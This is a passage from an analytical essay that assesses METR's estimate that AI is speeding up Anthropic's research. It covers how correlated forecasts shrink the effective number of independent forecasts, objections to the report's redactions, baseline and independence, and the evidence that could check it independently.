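|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for these forecasters. Each forecaster's error can be split into a part that everyone shares, such as a mistake in METR's estimate, and a part of their own. If the shared part is typically twice as large as the individual part, *r* is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If it is half as large, *r* is 0.2. For comparison, the estimate that 24 climate models were worth about eight independent ones implies a correlation of about 0.09.

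The correlation is almost certainly higher among some of the five than among others. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same equations and the same report. Cotra also used that report and thanks both of them for comments. Christiano and Mowshowitz gave other reasons. If the errors of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and every other pair has a correlation of 0.2, the average over all ten pairs is 0.38, and the five count as about two independent forecasts.

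Even that may be generous. Christiano's evidence comes from mathematics rather than from METR, but it has a similar weakness, since proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. If AI turns out to be much worse at research without clear answers, his forecasts and the AI Futures team's will all have been too early.

The formula assumes that all the forecasts concern the same event, are equally reliable, have no fixed bias, and get the same weight from the reader. These forecasts don't all concern the same event, since an SAR is not the same thing as a superintelligence that could overthrow a government. Christiano may also deserve more weight than the formula allows, because he sits on OpenAI's board and its safety committee and may know things the others don't.

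A low effective number also doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. If the METR report is right, the forecasters were right to follow it. But their forecasts together justify only about as much confidence as a single study, and their agreement adds little. With a correlation of 0.8, a sixth forecast based on the report would raise the effective number by about 0.01. An equally reliable forecast with unrelated errors would raise it by 1 if the reader weighted it properly, almost as much as the first five combined.

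### Objections to the report, and the replies

The most obvious objection is that outsiders can't check METR's conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence its team had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

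Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. That is a reasonable defense for keeping technical methods secret, but it is less convincing for figures such as the size of each cause's contribution, which might be possible to publish without saying how the research was done.

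Another objection is that AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to what it calls well-specified tasks and says it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. The data from OpenAI and Google that Naam uses suggest that progress on real work may be much slower, though he notes that Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. METR says AECI could also understate progress, because its growth has sometimes been slower than growth in what the models can do in practice. The difference between well-specified and messy work matters most for an SAR, which would have to do both.

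The baseline could also be too low. If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, even ordinary progress since then would look fast. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges this possibility. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is also consistent with it. Either the rest of the industry improved faster than Anthropic before October 2025, or it has accelerated less since then, or both. A company that is catching up with its competitors can double its rate of improvement without the most advanced AI improving any faster.

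The baseline also affects whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra says that to reach it, the company must be progressing twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. The central estimate of 1.9 is just under the required factor of two, and a faster baseline would put the company further below it.

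Finally, METR was there because Anthropic had invited it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. McCandlish says METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down. A high estimate could impress investors and make that call more urgent. None of this shows that Anthropic influenced the result, and the disagreements METR reports among its staff suggest that they weighed the evidence for themselves. But a company that expected an unflattering result could have declined to take part without readers knowing.

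### Which evidence would be an independent check

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis could supply numbers missing from METR's public report. But it would come from the same company and probably use the same data, so it wouldn't be an independent check.

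Evidence from other companies is more likely to be independent. According to *2027*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI released a system card on November 17 in which it rated one of its Astra models as having High capability for AI self-improvement. The post also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. These statements come from different data, but they are companies' descriptions of themselves, and none gives a speed that can be compared with 1.9. OpenAI's more detailed figures don't suggest a doubling. Its reported growth on its own capabilities index since August 2025 is only 17% faster than Epoch's trend for the best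 models, if the two scales are comparable.

Outsiders can also test for acceleration without access to any company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch traced to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in late 2024, so that acceleration falls largely within METR's baseline period. The test could be repeated with models released in 2027 to check for a further acceleration since October 2025, which the existing results can't confirm.

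Companies release their models some months after training them. As long as that delay stays constant, faster progress inside the leading companies should eventually make the scores of released models rise faster too. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, the best public score on its index would rise by seven points in six months. It would rise by about ten if the whole industry were moving 1.4 times as fast, and by about 13 at 1.9 times. Six months of new releases might be enough to tell a seven-point rise from a 13-point one, but probably not from a ten-point one.

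This test would still share AECI's bias towards checkable tasks. Revenue would avoid that bias. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a post by Mowshowitz, reports that Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. But revenue growth also depends on prices, competition and how fast customers adopt AI, so it can slow even while the models improve faster.

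The most informative check would be a study like METR's, done at OpenAI or Google by different people, with enough published data for others to repeat the main calculation. A company could also randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its newest models. That would measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on employees' beliefs or an index of test scores.
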